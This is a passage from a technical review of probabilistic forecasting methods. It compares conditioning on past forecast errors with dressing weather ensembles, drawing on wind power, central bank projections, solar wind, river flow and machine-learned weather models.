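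Mauch and colleagues avoid ranges altogether. They replace the forecast $F$ and the output $W$ by the logarithms of their odds, $F^*=\ln[F/(1-F)]$ and $W^*=\ln[W/(1-W)]$, and find that the transformed pairs are close to jointly normal. Their fit to the Texas data implies that, given the forecast, $W^*$ is normal with mean

$$-0.81+0.88\,(F^*+0.74)$$

and standard deviation 1.02. Transforming back gives 90% intervals from 0.01 to 0.26 for a forecast of 0.05, from 0.14 to 0.82 for a forecast of 0.50, and from 0.52 to 0.97 for a forecast of 0.90. One constant spread on the transformed scale thus reproduces both the changing width and the skew. The model has five parameters, where fitting a beta distribution in each of 50 ranges would take 100, and its intervals were close to those from a moving window of similar forecasts. However, the logarithm is undefined at zero output. That hardly matters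 for a whole grid, but a single farm often produces nothing.

### Wind speed near cut-off

You can't tell from predicted power alone whether the wind is close to the speed at which turbines shut down. Suppose a farm's turbines shut down at 25 m/s and the wind forecast has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. Predicted power is at full capacity for forecast speeds of both 18 m/s and 24 m/s. A shutdown is practically impossible at 18 m/s but has a probability of about 25% at 24 m/s, where the right predictive density has one peak at full power and another at zero.

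Forecast wind speed therefore has as good a physical justification as predicted power for use as a condition, at least in storms. But storm data are scarce. Klim had 14 cut-off events in 26 months, and at one error per event, collecting 300 errors would take 46 years. Even with five hourly errors from every shutdown, it would take nine years.

One way around this is to keep an archive of wind-speed errors instead of power errors and pass them through the power curve, as Lange did. Errors from ordinary days then help to forecast storms, and the 25% above can be calculated without any past shutdowns in the archive. However, the forecaster has to assume that the curve is accurate and that wind-speed errors in storms resemble those in light winds, which may not be true.

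### Lead time

Forecast errors grow with lead time until the forecast contains little more information than climatology, and then they level off. A weather model starts from an imperfect estimate of the state of the atmosphere, and small errors in that estimate grow as the model runs forward. If tomorrow morning's forecast has a front arriving an hour late, the timing error may grow to four hours by the day after. The latest measurement from the farm is also an excellent predictor of the next hour but a poor one of the next day.

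The shape of the distribution also changes with lead time. For a forecast of 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.04 at one hour ahead puts zero output more than six standard deviations away, so the limit has no effect. If the standard deviation is 0.15 at two days ahead, zero is only 1.7 standard deviations away, and the limit compresses the lower tail while the upper tail can extend farther.

Pooling the lead times would make the intervals much too wide at short lead times and too narrow at long ones. For example, if the errors are normal and their standard deviation rises evenly from 0.04 at 1 hour to 0.12 at 43 hours, a single 90% interval for all lead times would extend 0.137 on either side of the forecast. It would cover more than 99.9% of outcomes at 1 hour and about 75% at 43 hours.

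Most methods keep a separate sample of errors for each lead time. When forecasts are updated every hour, this barely slows the growth of each sample, because each measurement adds an error to every one. Dividing by power level slows it more, because each forecast falls into only one range. If the forecaster issues forecasts once a day, each lead time gains only one error a day and a sample of 300 takes ten months to fill. It then makes more sense to pool neighbouring lead times or to use lead time as a variable in a regression.

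The error distributions have to be conditioned on both lead time and predicted power, as a forecast at Klim from 18:00 on 27 January 2003 illustrates. The intervals were tight for the first few hours, when predicted power was low, and widened as it moved into the middle of the range. They narrowed at 20 to 25 hours, when predicted power was low again, and then widened slightly. Conditioning on lead time alone would have made the intervals widest at the end instead of in the middle.

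### Direction, neighbours, season and recent errors

The evidence for other conditions is weaker. Wind direction made no significant difference at Klim, where, as Pinson and Kariniotakis note, the point forecast already took the weather variables into account. A condition can only help if the remaining errors depend on it, and at a site surrounded by hills they might still depend on wind direction.

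Forecasts for neighbouring places are more promising. *Using Time-Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasts for Grid Management* (Becker and Weber, 2012) uses kernels to forecast the wind power feeding into a German grid node with 400 MW of capacity. Adding the point forecast for a nearby 743 MW node narrowed the prediction intervals. Becker and Weber trained on ten months of data but tested only on May 2012, which is too short a period to establish how large the gain is. One next step they propose is to find estimation methods that can handle more explanatory variables.

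Recent errors are less useful at longer lead times. If the latest known error has a correlation of $r$ with the error to be forecast, and the relation is linear, using it multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A correlation of 0.8 narrows the distribution by 40%, but a correlation of 0.3 narrows it by only 5%. Stathopoulos and colleagues found that errors stayed fairly consistent for about nine hours at one of the Cretan farms, while at another the correlation had dropped sharply within three to six hours. Recent errors can therefore sharpen a forecast a few hours ahead, but they would barely help a producer bidding a day ahead.

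When forecast errors are grouped by season, a January sample gains new errors for only one month a year, so by the next January its newest errors are almost a year old. Weather regimes recur more often, but the forecaster has to define them first. Lange (2003), in *Analysis of the uncertainty of wind power predictions*, proposed estimating uncertainty from the weather situation instead of using annual averages. The regime-switching method at Stateline also used measurements from nearby towers, so its lead can't be attributed to the regimes alone.

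### What each extra condition costs

A year of hourly forecasts gives 8,760 errors for each lead time. Suppose each condition keeps the 20% of cases most like today's, and the conditions are unrelated to one another. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sample sizes and the resulting uncertainty are:

| Conditions | Errors left | Standard error of the 5% quantile | Difference in spread that justifies the last split |
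|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,760 | 0.02σ | |
| One | 1,752 | 0.05σ | 3% |
| Two | 350 | 0.11σ | 6% |
| Three | 70 | 0.25σ | 14% |

The last column compares two kinds of mistake. Without the split, the forecaster uses a quantile that is systematically wrong for today's class. If the errors in that class have a standard deviation larger or smaller by a fraction $r$, the quantile is off by about $1.645\,r\sigma$. With the split, the systematic mistake disappears but the random one grows. The split pays when

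$$(1.645\,r\,\sigma)^2>\mathrm{SE}_{\text{split}}^2-\mathrm{SE}_{\text{pooled}}^2.$$

Predicted power easily passes this test because it can change the spread by a factor of several. A third condition that changes the spread by 10% fails it, even if the effect is real.

Real errors in neighbouring hours are usually correlated, which raises the threshold. Seventy hours may come from only a few weather systems. If ten neighbouring hours carry as much information as one independent case, all the standard errors grow by a factor of 3.2, and the figures in the last column become 9%, 19% and 43%.

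If the errors did not drift, collecting data for longer could fix small samples. Filling five power ranges with 300 errors each takes 1,500 hours, or about two months, if forecasts are spread evenly among the ranges, and longer if they are not. Adding a second condition with five classes makes 25 samples, which take at least 7,500 hours to fill. A third makes 125 samples, which take at least 37,500 hours, or more than four years.

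The forecasting system will probably change over four years. Suppose improvements reduce the standard deviation of its errors by 10% a year. A four-year archive would then give intervals about 25% too wide, and intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes would cover about 96%. A three-month archive would give intervals only about 1% too wide. The forecaster therefore has to choose between recent errors made under other conditions and older errors made under similar conditions.

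Models with few parameters ease this choice because they use every error to estimate the distribution at every power level. Examples are the five-parameter fit for Texas and the Horns Rev rule that makes a kernel's width depend on predicted power. However, the form these models assume may be wrong in the very conditions that have the least data.

### Economic forecasts, where there is little to divide

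Central banks have few past errors to condition on. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes economic projections four times a year, along with the typical size of past errors. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) explains how that size is calculated. The method averages the root-mean-square errors over the previous 20 years of up to six forecasters, including the Committee itself, the Federal Reserve's staff and two surveys of private forecasters. Each figure depends on the variable, the quarter the forecast was published and the number of years ahead, so lead time is the only real condition.

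Lead time matters as much here as it does for wind. For 1996–2015, the typical error for the unemployment rate rose from 0.13 percentage points for the current quarter to about 2 points three years ahead. Errors for inflation levelled off at about 1 point and those for GDP growth at about 2 points. At long range the errors were larger than the standard deviation of the outcomes, so the forecasts explained little or none of the variation.

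Twenty years of forecasts supply 20 errors for each lead time. Using several forecasters doesn't help much, because their errors are correlated at 0.85 to 0.98. If recessions affected three of the 20 years, a separate recession sample would contain three errors. Reifschneider and Tulip do not condition on the business cycle, citing simplicity and transparency. Instead, Committee members state whether they think uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to its historical average. In well over half of the projections from late 2007 on, most members judged the outlook more uncertain than normal. Members are conditioning by judgement, but their statements don't include a width for the error distribution.

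Without conditions, the error distribution depends heavily on the window of past years used to estimate it. The error ranges for GDP growth and unemployment were substantially larger for 1996–2015 than for 1988–2007, mainly because of the financial crisis. As Reifschneider and Tulip point out, using the later window implicitly assumes one such crisis every 20 years. If the method stays the same, the errors for 2008 will leave the window in 2029, and the ranges will tend to shrink whatever the outlook is then.

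If errors are normal, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one typical error of the forecast. For unemployment the share was 73% to 85%, depending on lead time, probably because the crisis years raised the average error enough that most ordinary years fell within the range. With 20 independent errors, the standard error of the share would be about 10 points, so even a gap of this size is weak evidence.

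Having so few errors also makes bias hard to handle. Short-term interest rates averaged 1.8 percentage points below forecasts made 13 quarters ahead, so dressing with the raw errors would shift today's forecast down by that amount. Reifschneider and Tulip instead centre the range on the forecast, arguing that forecasters learn from their mistakes. They do consider the level of interest rates important, because rates near their lower limit have much more room to rise than to fall. A wind farm's forecast errors are skewed in the same way near zero output.

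The Federal Reserve (2026) still released projections from its September meeting, but the practice may change. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reported that the chairman, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection in June and had begun reviewing the bank's communications.

### Matching whole scenarios in the solar wind

With a long enough record, a forecaster can compare whole situations instead of one or two variables. *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* (da Silva, Parlikar and colleagues, 2026) does this for the speed at Earth of the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. Its point forecasts came from a simulation run over 2010 to 2020, one to seven days ahead. Four forecasts a day gave about 16,000 past cases for each lead time.

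They describe each case by the observed speeds over the last 12 hours, the model's predictions for those hours, and its predictions from now until the target time. The recent values show whether the model is currently accurate. The upcoming ones show whether the forecast includes something hard to predict, such as a fast stream overtaking a slow one. At six-hour steps, this takes about 16 numbers for a three-day forecast.

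The method measures the similarity of two cases by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance $d$ between their lists. It finds the 275 nearest past cases, weights each in proportion to $1/d^2$, and adds their errors to the current forecast. It then fits a skew normal distribution, a bell curve with a third parameter that stretches one tail, to the results. This improved the scores considerably over a plain normal distribution.

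Weights of this kind can concentrate on very few cases. The effective number of cases behind a weighted distribution is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Three neighbours at distances of 10, 20 and 40 get weights of 76%, 19% and 5%, which is equivalent to 1.6 equally weighted cases. The number of independent cases may be even lower, because many of the 275 neighbours are consecutive six-hour steps from the same episode.

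The distance also gives every number in the list equal weight. At one day ahead, half of the eight or so numbers describe the last 12 hours, and at seven days ahead only an eighth do. This drop is useful because recent errors matter less at longer range, but it results from the length of the list, not from any estimate of how much each number matters.

The forecasts were well calibrated. Three days ahead, the 25%, 50% and 75% ranges contained 25.8%, 50.3% and 74.3% of the observations. Averaged over all levels, the gap between stated and observed coverage was 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on lead time. The gap was 3.5 to 4.7 points for a normal distribution of fixed width around the raw forecast.

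This comparison doesn't show that matching scenarios improved calibration, because dressing every forecast with all 16,000 errors would also have produced distributions that were nearly calibrated overall. The study reports neither a CRPS nor an average width, so it's unclear how much sharper the conditional distributions were.

The evidence from the point forecasts is better. Using the mean of each fitted distribution as a new point forecast cut the root-mean-square error from 104.7 to 71.5 km/s one day ahead, from 103.5 to 87.3 km/s three days ahead, and from 114.7 to 99.6 km/s seven days ahead. The gain was largest at the shortest lead time, as expected if recent observations supplied much of it. Up to five days ahead, the corrected forecasts, unlike the raw ones, also beat repeating the speed observed 27 days (one solar rotation) earlier.

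da Silva and colleagues chose the 275 neighbours and the 12-hour window by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best calibration. Too few neighbours left too little data for the fit, and too many brought in irrelevant cases. A longer window made comparable cases harder to find, even in 11 years of data. To avoid testing on nearly identical cases, they excluded neighbours within one solar rotation of each forecast. But they tuned and scored on the same years, and a forecast for 2010 could draw on errors from 2012, which a real forecaster would not have had.

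### Testing whether a condition earns its place

The simplest way to test a candidate condition is to sort the existing method's forecasts by it and check the coverage in each class. If the 90% intervals cover 84% of outcomes in westerly winds and 95% in easterly ones, wind direction contains information that the method does not capture. If coverage is about 90% in every class, and the individual quantiles are also close to their nominal coverage, splitting the archive by direction would mostly give the same distributions with more noise.

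A gap in coverage shows that the condition matters, but the archive may still be too small to exploit it. To find out, the forecaster has to build the error distributions with and without the condition and score both versions on a later period, using the CRPS or the quantile score at the level the user needs. Each version should use the sample size or bandwidth that works best for it. Otherwise the comparison may only show that one version had more data.

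The comparison should average scores over blocks long enough to be roughly independent. Suppose the condition lowers the CRPS by an average of 0.0008 over a year, and the weekly averages of this gain have a standard deviation of 0.004. The standard error over 52 weeks is then 0.00055, so the gain is about 1.4 standard errors from zero. That is too weak to justify a more complicated system, though it might justify another year of testing.

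When a condition does not improve the forecasts, a placebo test helps to explain why. The forecaster shuffles the condition's values at random in whole weeks, to preserve their persistence, and runs the method again. The shuffled values carry no information, so any worsening relative to using no condition comes only from dividing the archive. If the real condition does clearly better than the placebo but no better than using no condition, it is informative but the archive is too small. Wider classes, a kernel or a model with few parameters may then help. If the real condition does no better than the placebo, the forecaster should drop it.

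The more conditions a forecaster tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will look significant. If ten useless conditions each have a 5% chance of looking significant, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 40%. The forecaster should therefore set aside a final stretch of data before trying any conditions, and use it only once, to test the one selected.

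## Whether a single forecast carries enough information

Predicted power, lead time and forecast wind speed all come with the point forecast, so a forecaster can condition on them without obtaining more data. A weather ensemble or a density forecast of the wind takes more work to obtain and to convert into power. The extra work is worthwhile only if it adds enough information about future power output beyond what the point forecast and its past errors provide.

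### What each route keeps and discards

Let $W$ be the weather at a wind farm at the target time and $Y$ the farm's output. Given what the forecaster knows today, the variance of the output has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid W)]+\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid W]).$$

The first part is conversion uncertainty. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the wind exactly, because air density varies, turbines stop for repairs, and a whole farm's output depends on more than the wind speed at one mast. The second part is weather uncertainty, transformed by the power curve.

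Dressing a point forecast means estimating its total uncertainty from the archive, without separating weather uncertainty from other sources of error. Past errors reflect every fault in the forecasting chain, including unidentified ones, and adding them to the forecast also removes a steady bias. But the estimate is an average over similar past days, so it doesn't capture anything unusual about today's weather uncertainty. Dressing an ensemble takes the weather uncertainty from the spread of today's members and uses the archive only for the rest, so each part has to be estimated correctly on its own.

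The direct route does without a point forecast of power. It combines a density forecast $g(w)$ of the weather with an estimate of how output is distributed at each value of the weather:

$$f(y)=\int f(y\mid w)\,g(w)\,dw.$$

This approach keeps both kinds of uncertainty, along with any skew or second peak that the power curve creates. However, it discards the operator's existing power forecasts, including corrections that may have taken years to develop, and it needs wind data to estimate $f(y\mid w)$.

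The direct route becomes a form of ensemble dressing when $g$ consists of $m$ equally likely ensemble members $w_j$. The integral is then the average of $f(y\mid w_j)$ over the members, and the kernels come from a model of the power curve.

### Why average scores may differ so little

Suppose conversion uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.08 of capacity every day. Weather uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.05 on nine days out of ten and 0.15 on the tenth, when a front is due and its timing is unclear. The total standard deviation is 0.094 on ordinary days and 0.17 on the uncertain ones. A forecaster who cannot tell the days apart and issues a normal density with the overall standard deviation uses 0.104 every day.

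On ordinary days the resulting 90% intervals are about 11% too wide, which does little harm, but on the uncertain days they cover only 69% of outcomes. If the errors are normally distributed on each kind of day, the average CRPS is still only about 1% worse than that of a forecaster who knows the right spread every day. About three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the day's uncertainty comes on a tenth of the days, so it looks small when averaged over the year. Two routes that test about equal on average may therefore still differ greatly on the days that matter most to a grid operator.

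### Building the density from the wind

Jeon and Taylor argued that earlier forecasters had left out either the uncertainty of the wind or the uncertainty of its conversion to power. Those who used a fixed power curve to convert a wind density into power ignored the conversion uncertainty. Juban, Fugon and Kariniotakis used kernels for the conversion but conditioned on a point forecast of the wind, and Taylor and Jeon later objected that this leaves out the wind's uncertainty. The objection holds if the kernels are fitted to measured winds. If they are fitted to past forecast winds and the outputs that followed, the density already includes the average error of the wind forecast and misses only how that error varies from day to day.

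Their own method has a wind model and a power model. The wind model is a time series model of the wind's east–west and north–south components, fitted to the farm's own measurements. Its variance rises after large forecast errors, so the wind density is wider in unsettled spells, even without an ensemble. The power model is a conditional kernel density of output given the wind. The forecaster computes and stores the density of output for a grid of possible winds, 14,641 of them when direction is included. The wind model then generates 1,000 possible winds for the target hour, and the forecaster looks up the stored density for each one and averages these densities.

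Jeon and Taylor tested this on hourly data from 2006 for four wind farms on Crete, with capacities between 2.8 and 16.3 MW, and evaluated the forecasts on the last quarter of each record. The table gives the average CRPS in MW, using wind speed and direction. The first column is a simple benchmark, a smoothed distribution of the last ten days' output.

| Lead time | Last ten days of output | Wind density, fixed power curve | Wind density, kernel estimate of power |
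|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.79 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 9–12 hours | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 25–48 hours | 1.80 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| 61–72 hours | 1.78 | 1.61 | 1.57 |

Allowing for conversion uncertainty improved the CRPS by 7% one hour ahead but by only about 2% three days ahead, when the wind itself was much harder to predict. Giving less weight to old data lowered the scores by a further 0.01 to 0.02. The improvement in the tails was much larger. The share of outcomes below the 5% quantile was off by an average of 17.7 percentage points with the fixed power curve and 3.2 points with the kernels. At the 95% quantile, the averages were 4.7 and 1.7 points.

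This is good evidence that a fixed power curve makes the densities too narrow. It doesn't show that the direct route beats dressing, because Jeon and Taylor did not include a dressed point forecast. The advantage over the ten-day benchmark shrank from 64% at one hour to 12% at three days, since a model of past wind contains little information about the weather several days ahead.

### A point forecast plus an error quantile

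Three years later, Taylor and Jeon made the missing comparison, using two of the Cretan wind farms and Sotavento in Spain. They compared the direct approach with the regression described earlier, which adds an error quantile to a crude point forecast. The regression also used the lead time, the latest output and the latest wind speed, so it had more information than the single forecast.

The quantile scores below are in thousandths of capacity, averaged over the three farms. The kernel columns show results for the direct route, with bandwidths tuned separately for each quantile.

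| Lead time | 25% quantile: kernels | 25% quantile: regression | 75% quantile: kernels | 75% quantile: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34 | 23 | 36 | 28 |
| 3–4 hours | 42 | 41 | 51 | 48 |
| 9–12 hours | 55 | 60 | 74 | 72 |
| 25–48 hours | 67 | 67 | 109 | 98 |
| 61–72 hours | 68 | 71 | 121 | 104 |

The regression was clearly better one hour ahead. It stayed better at the 75% quantile but became slightly worse at the 25% quantile from about five hours on. The two methods were close at the outer quantiles at every lead time. A pragmatic method with a crude point forecast thus performed comparably to one that modelled the wind and the power curve explicitly.

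The median scores, on which the kernels appeared to win easily, deserve little weight. For any fixed forecast value, the average of its scores as a 25% quantile and as a 75% quantile equals its score as a median. At Sotavento the tuned kernels scored 40 at the median, so using that median forecast for both quartiles would have given an average quartile score of 40. The kernels' own quartile forecasts had an average score of about 64. It is hard to believe that a properly tuned forecast would do so much better with its central interval shrunk to a point. The regression's scores have a similar problem. One hour ahead, it scored 65 at the median and 23 at the 25% quantile, but a value that scores 23 as a 25% quantile can score at most 46 as a median. Some of the median scores are probably mistakes, or some of the median forecasts were very poorly fitted.

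Neither method used a weather model, so both had almost no information about weather that had yet to reach the farm, which is most of what a producer needs when bidding a day ahead. Taylor and Jeon suggested replacing their simulated winds with a weather ensemble in future work. Their test supports dressing when the only data are the farm's own measurements, but it doesn't show how the approaches compare when a weather forecast is available.

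### The Meuse and the Rhine

Verkade and colleagues ran the most direct test of a dressed single forecast against a dressed ensemble. The test was for the Dutch river forecasting service, which already dressed a single streamflow forecast and wanted to know whether using ensembles would improve its forecasts. In river forecasting, the weather uncertainty comes from forecasts of rain and temperature, and a hydrological model takes the place of the power curve, converting rain into streamflow.

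They studied one location on the Meuse (St Pieter, near Maastricht) and three in the Rhine basin. Metz lies in the headwaters of the Moselle, Cochem near its outlet, and Lobith where the Rhine enters the Netherlands. The two basins had different forecasts:

| | Meuse | Rhine |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts | about 1,400, from 2007 to 2011 | about 2,900, from 1990 to 2008 |
| Ensemble members | 16 | 5 |
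| Longest lead time | 7 days | 10 days |

On the Meuse, the weather forecasts ended after five and a half days, so the forecasters assumed no rain and a temperature of 8°C for the remaining 36 hours. A flood wave takes about 36 hours to travel down from the French–Belgian border.

Both methods used quantile regression to estimate 50 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, as linear functions of the forecast flow, but they used different errors. For the single forecast, Verkade and colleagues used its past errors, which combine weather and hydrological uncertainty, and fitted separate lines for each lead time. For the ensemble, they ran the river model on observed rain and temperature instead of forecasts, so its errors against measured flow contained only hydrological uncertainty. They dressed each member with the distribution of these errors and averaged the results. To test the methods, they left out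 one year at a time, fitted the regressions to the other years and scored the forecasts for the omitted year.

Their ensemble method relies on the weather ensemble being unbiased and having the right spread, because no later step corrects it. Suppose weather uncertainty contributes an error with a standard deviation of 100 m³/s, hydrological uncertainty contributes 80, and the ensemble members have a spread of only 60. The total error then has a standard deviation of 128 m³/s, but the dressed ensemble's is only 100, so its 90% intervals cover about 80% of outcomes. The dressed single forecast would have the right average spread, since its archive of past errors includes both sources.

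Even a perfect ensemble is too narrow on average when it has few members. If the members and the real weather are independent draws from the same distribution with variance $M$, the outcome has variance $1.2M$ around the mean of five members, while the expected variance among the members (with divisor five) is $0.8M$. If hydrological uncertainty also has variance $M$, the standard deviation of the dressed density is about 10% too small. With the 16 members used on the Meuse, it would be about 3% too small.

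### What the river test found

The results roughly match that reasoning. The dressed single forecasts were more reliable than the dressed ensembles, most clearly at St Pieter, where the ensembles forecast too much water. Averaged over all cases, the single forecasts had almost no bias at any lead time. The dressed ensembles were too high at St Pieter and Metz and too low at Cochem and Lobith.

After 24 hours, the dressed ensembles were noticeably narrower than the dressed single forecasts at every location, especially at high flows. The two methods often had similar CRPS and Brier scores, with larger gaps at longer lead times and higher flows. The ensembles scored slightly better overall because of their results at St Pieter and Metz, while the single forecasts did slightly better at Cochem and Lobith. Resampling the record in blocks averaging ten days showed that the ensembles' gains in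 skill at St Pieter and Metz could be due to chance.

Verkade and colleagues found that dressed single forecasts gave too little probability to high flows, but this result is uncertain because they sorted the cases by observed flow. Selecting days by their outcome makes even a perfectly calibrated forecast look too low on the high days. The highest group, the top 5% of flows, also held only about 60 forecasts on the Meuse and 150 on the Rhine, and many of those must come from the same floods.

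The single forecast was also at a disadvantage because it was one member picked from the ensemble, and a single member is a poorer point forecast than the ensemble average. In the five-member example above, the error of one member has a variance of $2M$ from the weather alone, compared with $1.2M$ for the average. Once the hydrological part is included, dressing one member gives a standard deviation about 17% larger than dressing the average, though the regression would recover a little of that by pulling extreme forecasts towards the middle. On the Meuse, Verkade and colleagues got similar results with each of the 16 members. This shows that the choice of member hardly matters, but not how a dressed ensemble average would have performed. Since the single forecast nearly matched the ensemble despite its disadvantage, a dressed average might well have beaten the ensemble.

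Verkade and colleagues also make an argument for ensembles that their scores can't test. An archive contains few extreme floods, and changes in land use and climate alter how a basin responds to rain. A forecaster with an ensemble can run extreme rainfall through the river model and simulate flows that don't appear in the archive. This helps only if the model is realistic at such flows, but past errors alone can't be used to simulate them.

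### Seventy-three wind farms in Great Britain

In *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, Dantas and Browell (2025) used far more data to find the point at which one of the two kinds of uncertainty overtakes the other for wind power. Their data covered the output of 34 onshore and 39 offshore farms between 2019 and 2023. They tested on 2021, 2022 and 2023 in turn, training only on earlier years. They left out periods when the grid operator had curtailed a farm, and assumed that each farm's available capacity was known.

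Weather uncertainty was measured by converting each of ECMWF's 50 ensemble members to power and taking the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the results. Conversion uncertainty was the same distance in the power model's distribution for each member, averaged over the members. Conversion uncertainty stayed roughly constant with lead time, while weather uncertainty grew. Conversion uncertainty was generally larger up to about 48 hours ahead, and weather uncertainty typically overtook it two to three days ahead, though the timing varied a great deal between wind farms and tended to be earlier offshore. Complex terrain probably explains part of that difference, since a coarse weather model represents wind over open sea more accurately than wind over hills.

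The CRPS showed a similar pattern. One method estimated 19 quantiles of power directly from a single high-resolution weather forecast, using gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). The other converted the ensemble members to power with a single-valued model and fitted a gamma distribution whose mean and spread depended on those of the members. The single-forecast method was better at short lead times, but the ensemble method was better from about four days ahead on land and three days ahead offshore. At some offshore farms, the ensemble method was better at every lead time.

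Dantas and Browell then combined the two kinds of uncertainty by dressing the ensemble. For member $j$, the power model gives a median and the quartiles $\hat q_j^{(25)}$ and $\hat q_j^{(75)}$. The member's kernel is a normal curve centred on the median, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_j=\lambda_0+\lambda_1\left(\hat q_j^{(75)}-\hat q_j^{(25)}\right).$$

At Horns Rev, Pinson and Madsen made the kernel width a fixed function of predicted power. Here the width also depends on the other weather variables in the power model. A beta cumulative distribution function then transforms the cumulative probability $z$ given by the average of the kernels. With both beta parameters equal to 2, $z$ becomes $3z^2-2z^3$, so a 10% chance of an outcome below a given value becomes 2.8%. This step can therefore narrow the distribution, which ordinary kernel dressing can't do. Each lead time needs four parameters,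 chosen to minimise the CRPS.

Whether the dressed ensemble beats the single forecast depends on the data each receives. The archived ensemble had 50 members, with values every six hours on a coarse grid and no wind speeds at 100 m, close to the height of a turbine's hub. The single forecast had hourly values for the first 90 hours, a much finer grid and winds at both 10 m and 100 m. When Dantas and Browell restricted the single forecast to the ensemble's variables and time steps, the dressed ensemble matched it on the first day and beat it from two days ahead. Against the full single forecast, the dressed ensemble did worse up to the day ahead and better beyond that, so a producer bidding for tomorrow would have done better, on average, with the single forecast.

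Dantas and Browell also compared the methods on days when the members disagreed unusually strongly, selecting forecasts whose ensemble spread was above a chosen quantile of its past values. This selection is fair because the spread is known at issue time. On those days the dressed ensemble outperformed the better of the two reference methods at every lead time, including the first day, where the two had performed equally on average. The single forecast in this test was the restricted version, so Dantas and Browell have not shown that the ensemble would beat a detailed forecast on such days. But the pattern matches the worked example above, where the yearly average almost hides the gain on uncertain days.

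### Single forecasts from machine-learned weather models

Machine-learned weather models have made the single forecast relevant again, because many of them produce one forecast per run, often a very accurate one. A forecaster who wants probabilities must either dress that forecast or run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, tried both with Pangu-Weather, one of the first such models to outperform physics-based forecasts. They fitted their dressing methods, including EasyUQ, on data from 2018–2021 and tested them on Europe in 2022, for temperature, wind and the height of the 500 hPa pressure level. The resulting forecasts improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for lead times of up to five days.

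A forecaster who compares two equally good methods at 31 lead times, testing each separately at the 10% level, should expect about three false alarms. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, therefore computed confidence bands that hold for all lead times at once and applied them to forecasts of temperature 2 m above the ground at 35,200 European grid points. Pangu-Weather dressed with EasyUQ was significantly better than the ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead, but the ensemble was more accurate beyond 150 hours.

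These results favour dressing more than they should, because the ensemble in both studies had no statistical correction. EasyUQ removes the typical errors of the forecast it dresses, while a raw ensemble keeps its biases and its lack of spread. The largest gains in the study by Pohle and colleagues were on coasts and in mountains, where local biases tend to be large. The reference data also favoured Pangu-Weather, because Bülte and colleagues started it from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and scored all the forecasts against ERA5.

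Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, applied the existing correction system of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology to three ECMWF forecasts: the single machine-learned forecast AIFS, the single physics-based forecast HRES and the physics-based ensemble. They scored forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind speed at 569 weather stations, up to ten days ahead, over about 16 weeks from April to July 2024.

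The system first removes the average error of the previous 30 days at each place and lead time. It then uses a sliding scale to turn a single forecast into probabilities of exceeding a set of thresholds. If the scale ran from 2°C below a threshold to 2°C above it, for example, a forecast of 21°C would give a 75% chance of exceeding 20°C. Finally, the system compares its probabilities from the last 30 days with how often the thresholds were exceeded, and adjusts new probabilities to match. In effect, the sliding scale is a kernel of fixed width, and the last step is a conditional correction based on past errors.

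After this treatment the three forecasts had similar squared errors in the first days. For temperature and dew point, the dressed AIFS forecast had a CRPS close to that of the corrected ensemble early in the ten days. At 12 hours ahead, the single forecasts looked, if anything, slightly more reliable than the ensemble. In some cases the correction gave an improvement equivalent to a few days of lead time. Much of the single forecast's apparent advantage over the raw ECMWF ensemble therefore disappears once the ensemble gets a comparable correction, though this comparison is rough because the models, regions and seasons differ.

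Trotta and colleagues also combined the forecasts, with weights fitted on one half of the record and applied to the other. A blend of HRES, the ensemble and AIFS had a significantly better CRPS than a blend of HRES and the ensemble alone, even in cases where AIFS was less accurate than one of the other two. The machine-learned AIFS forecast therefore contained information that the ensemble lacked, despite being a single number at each place and time. However, the test covered only one autumn and early winter, and the blend was less sharp than it could have been because it was not recalibrated after mixing.

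### What the comparisons leave unsettled

In nearly every test, the methods differed in their data as well as in how they built the density. The Dutch single forecast was one ensemble member, while the British single forecast had more detailed weather data than the ensemble. The early tests of Pangu-Weather compared a dressed forecast with an uncorrected ensemble, and Taylor and Jeon's wind farm comparison used no weather model. A fair test would build three densities from the same ensemble by dressing one member with its past errors, dressing the ensemble average the same way, and dressing all the members with kernels. If the dressed average did as well as the dressed members, the gain from ensembles would be mainly a better point forecast.

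Such a test should also include the ensemble average dressed with errors from days of similar spread. Spread is a single number, so matching days on it alone avoids Roulston and Smith's objection that the atmosphere has too many states for an archive to contain good matches for today's. The gamma distribution in the British study is similar to this method, although it assumes a shape. If spread were enough, the individual members would add little to an ordinary conditional dressing, except on days when they split into separate groups, as on the Thursday in the earlier example, when half the members were near 0.10 and half near 0.90.

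The tests are also short for detecting such small effects. In the worked example above, perfect knowledge of each day's uncertainty improved the CRPS by only about 1%, which would be difficult to detect in 16 weeks of weather or 1,400 overlapping river forecasts. Dantas and Browell sorted cases by ensemble spread, which makes the difference easier to see by concentrating it in fewer cases. Other studies would have to do the same to show how general their result is.

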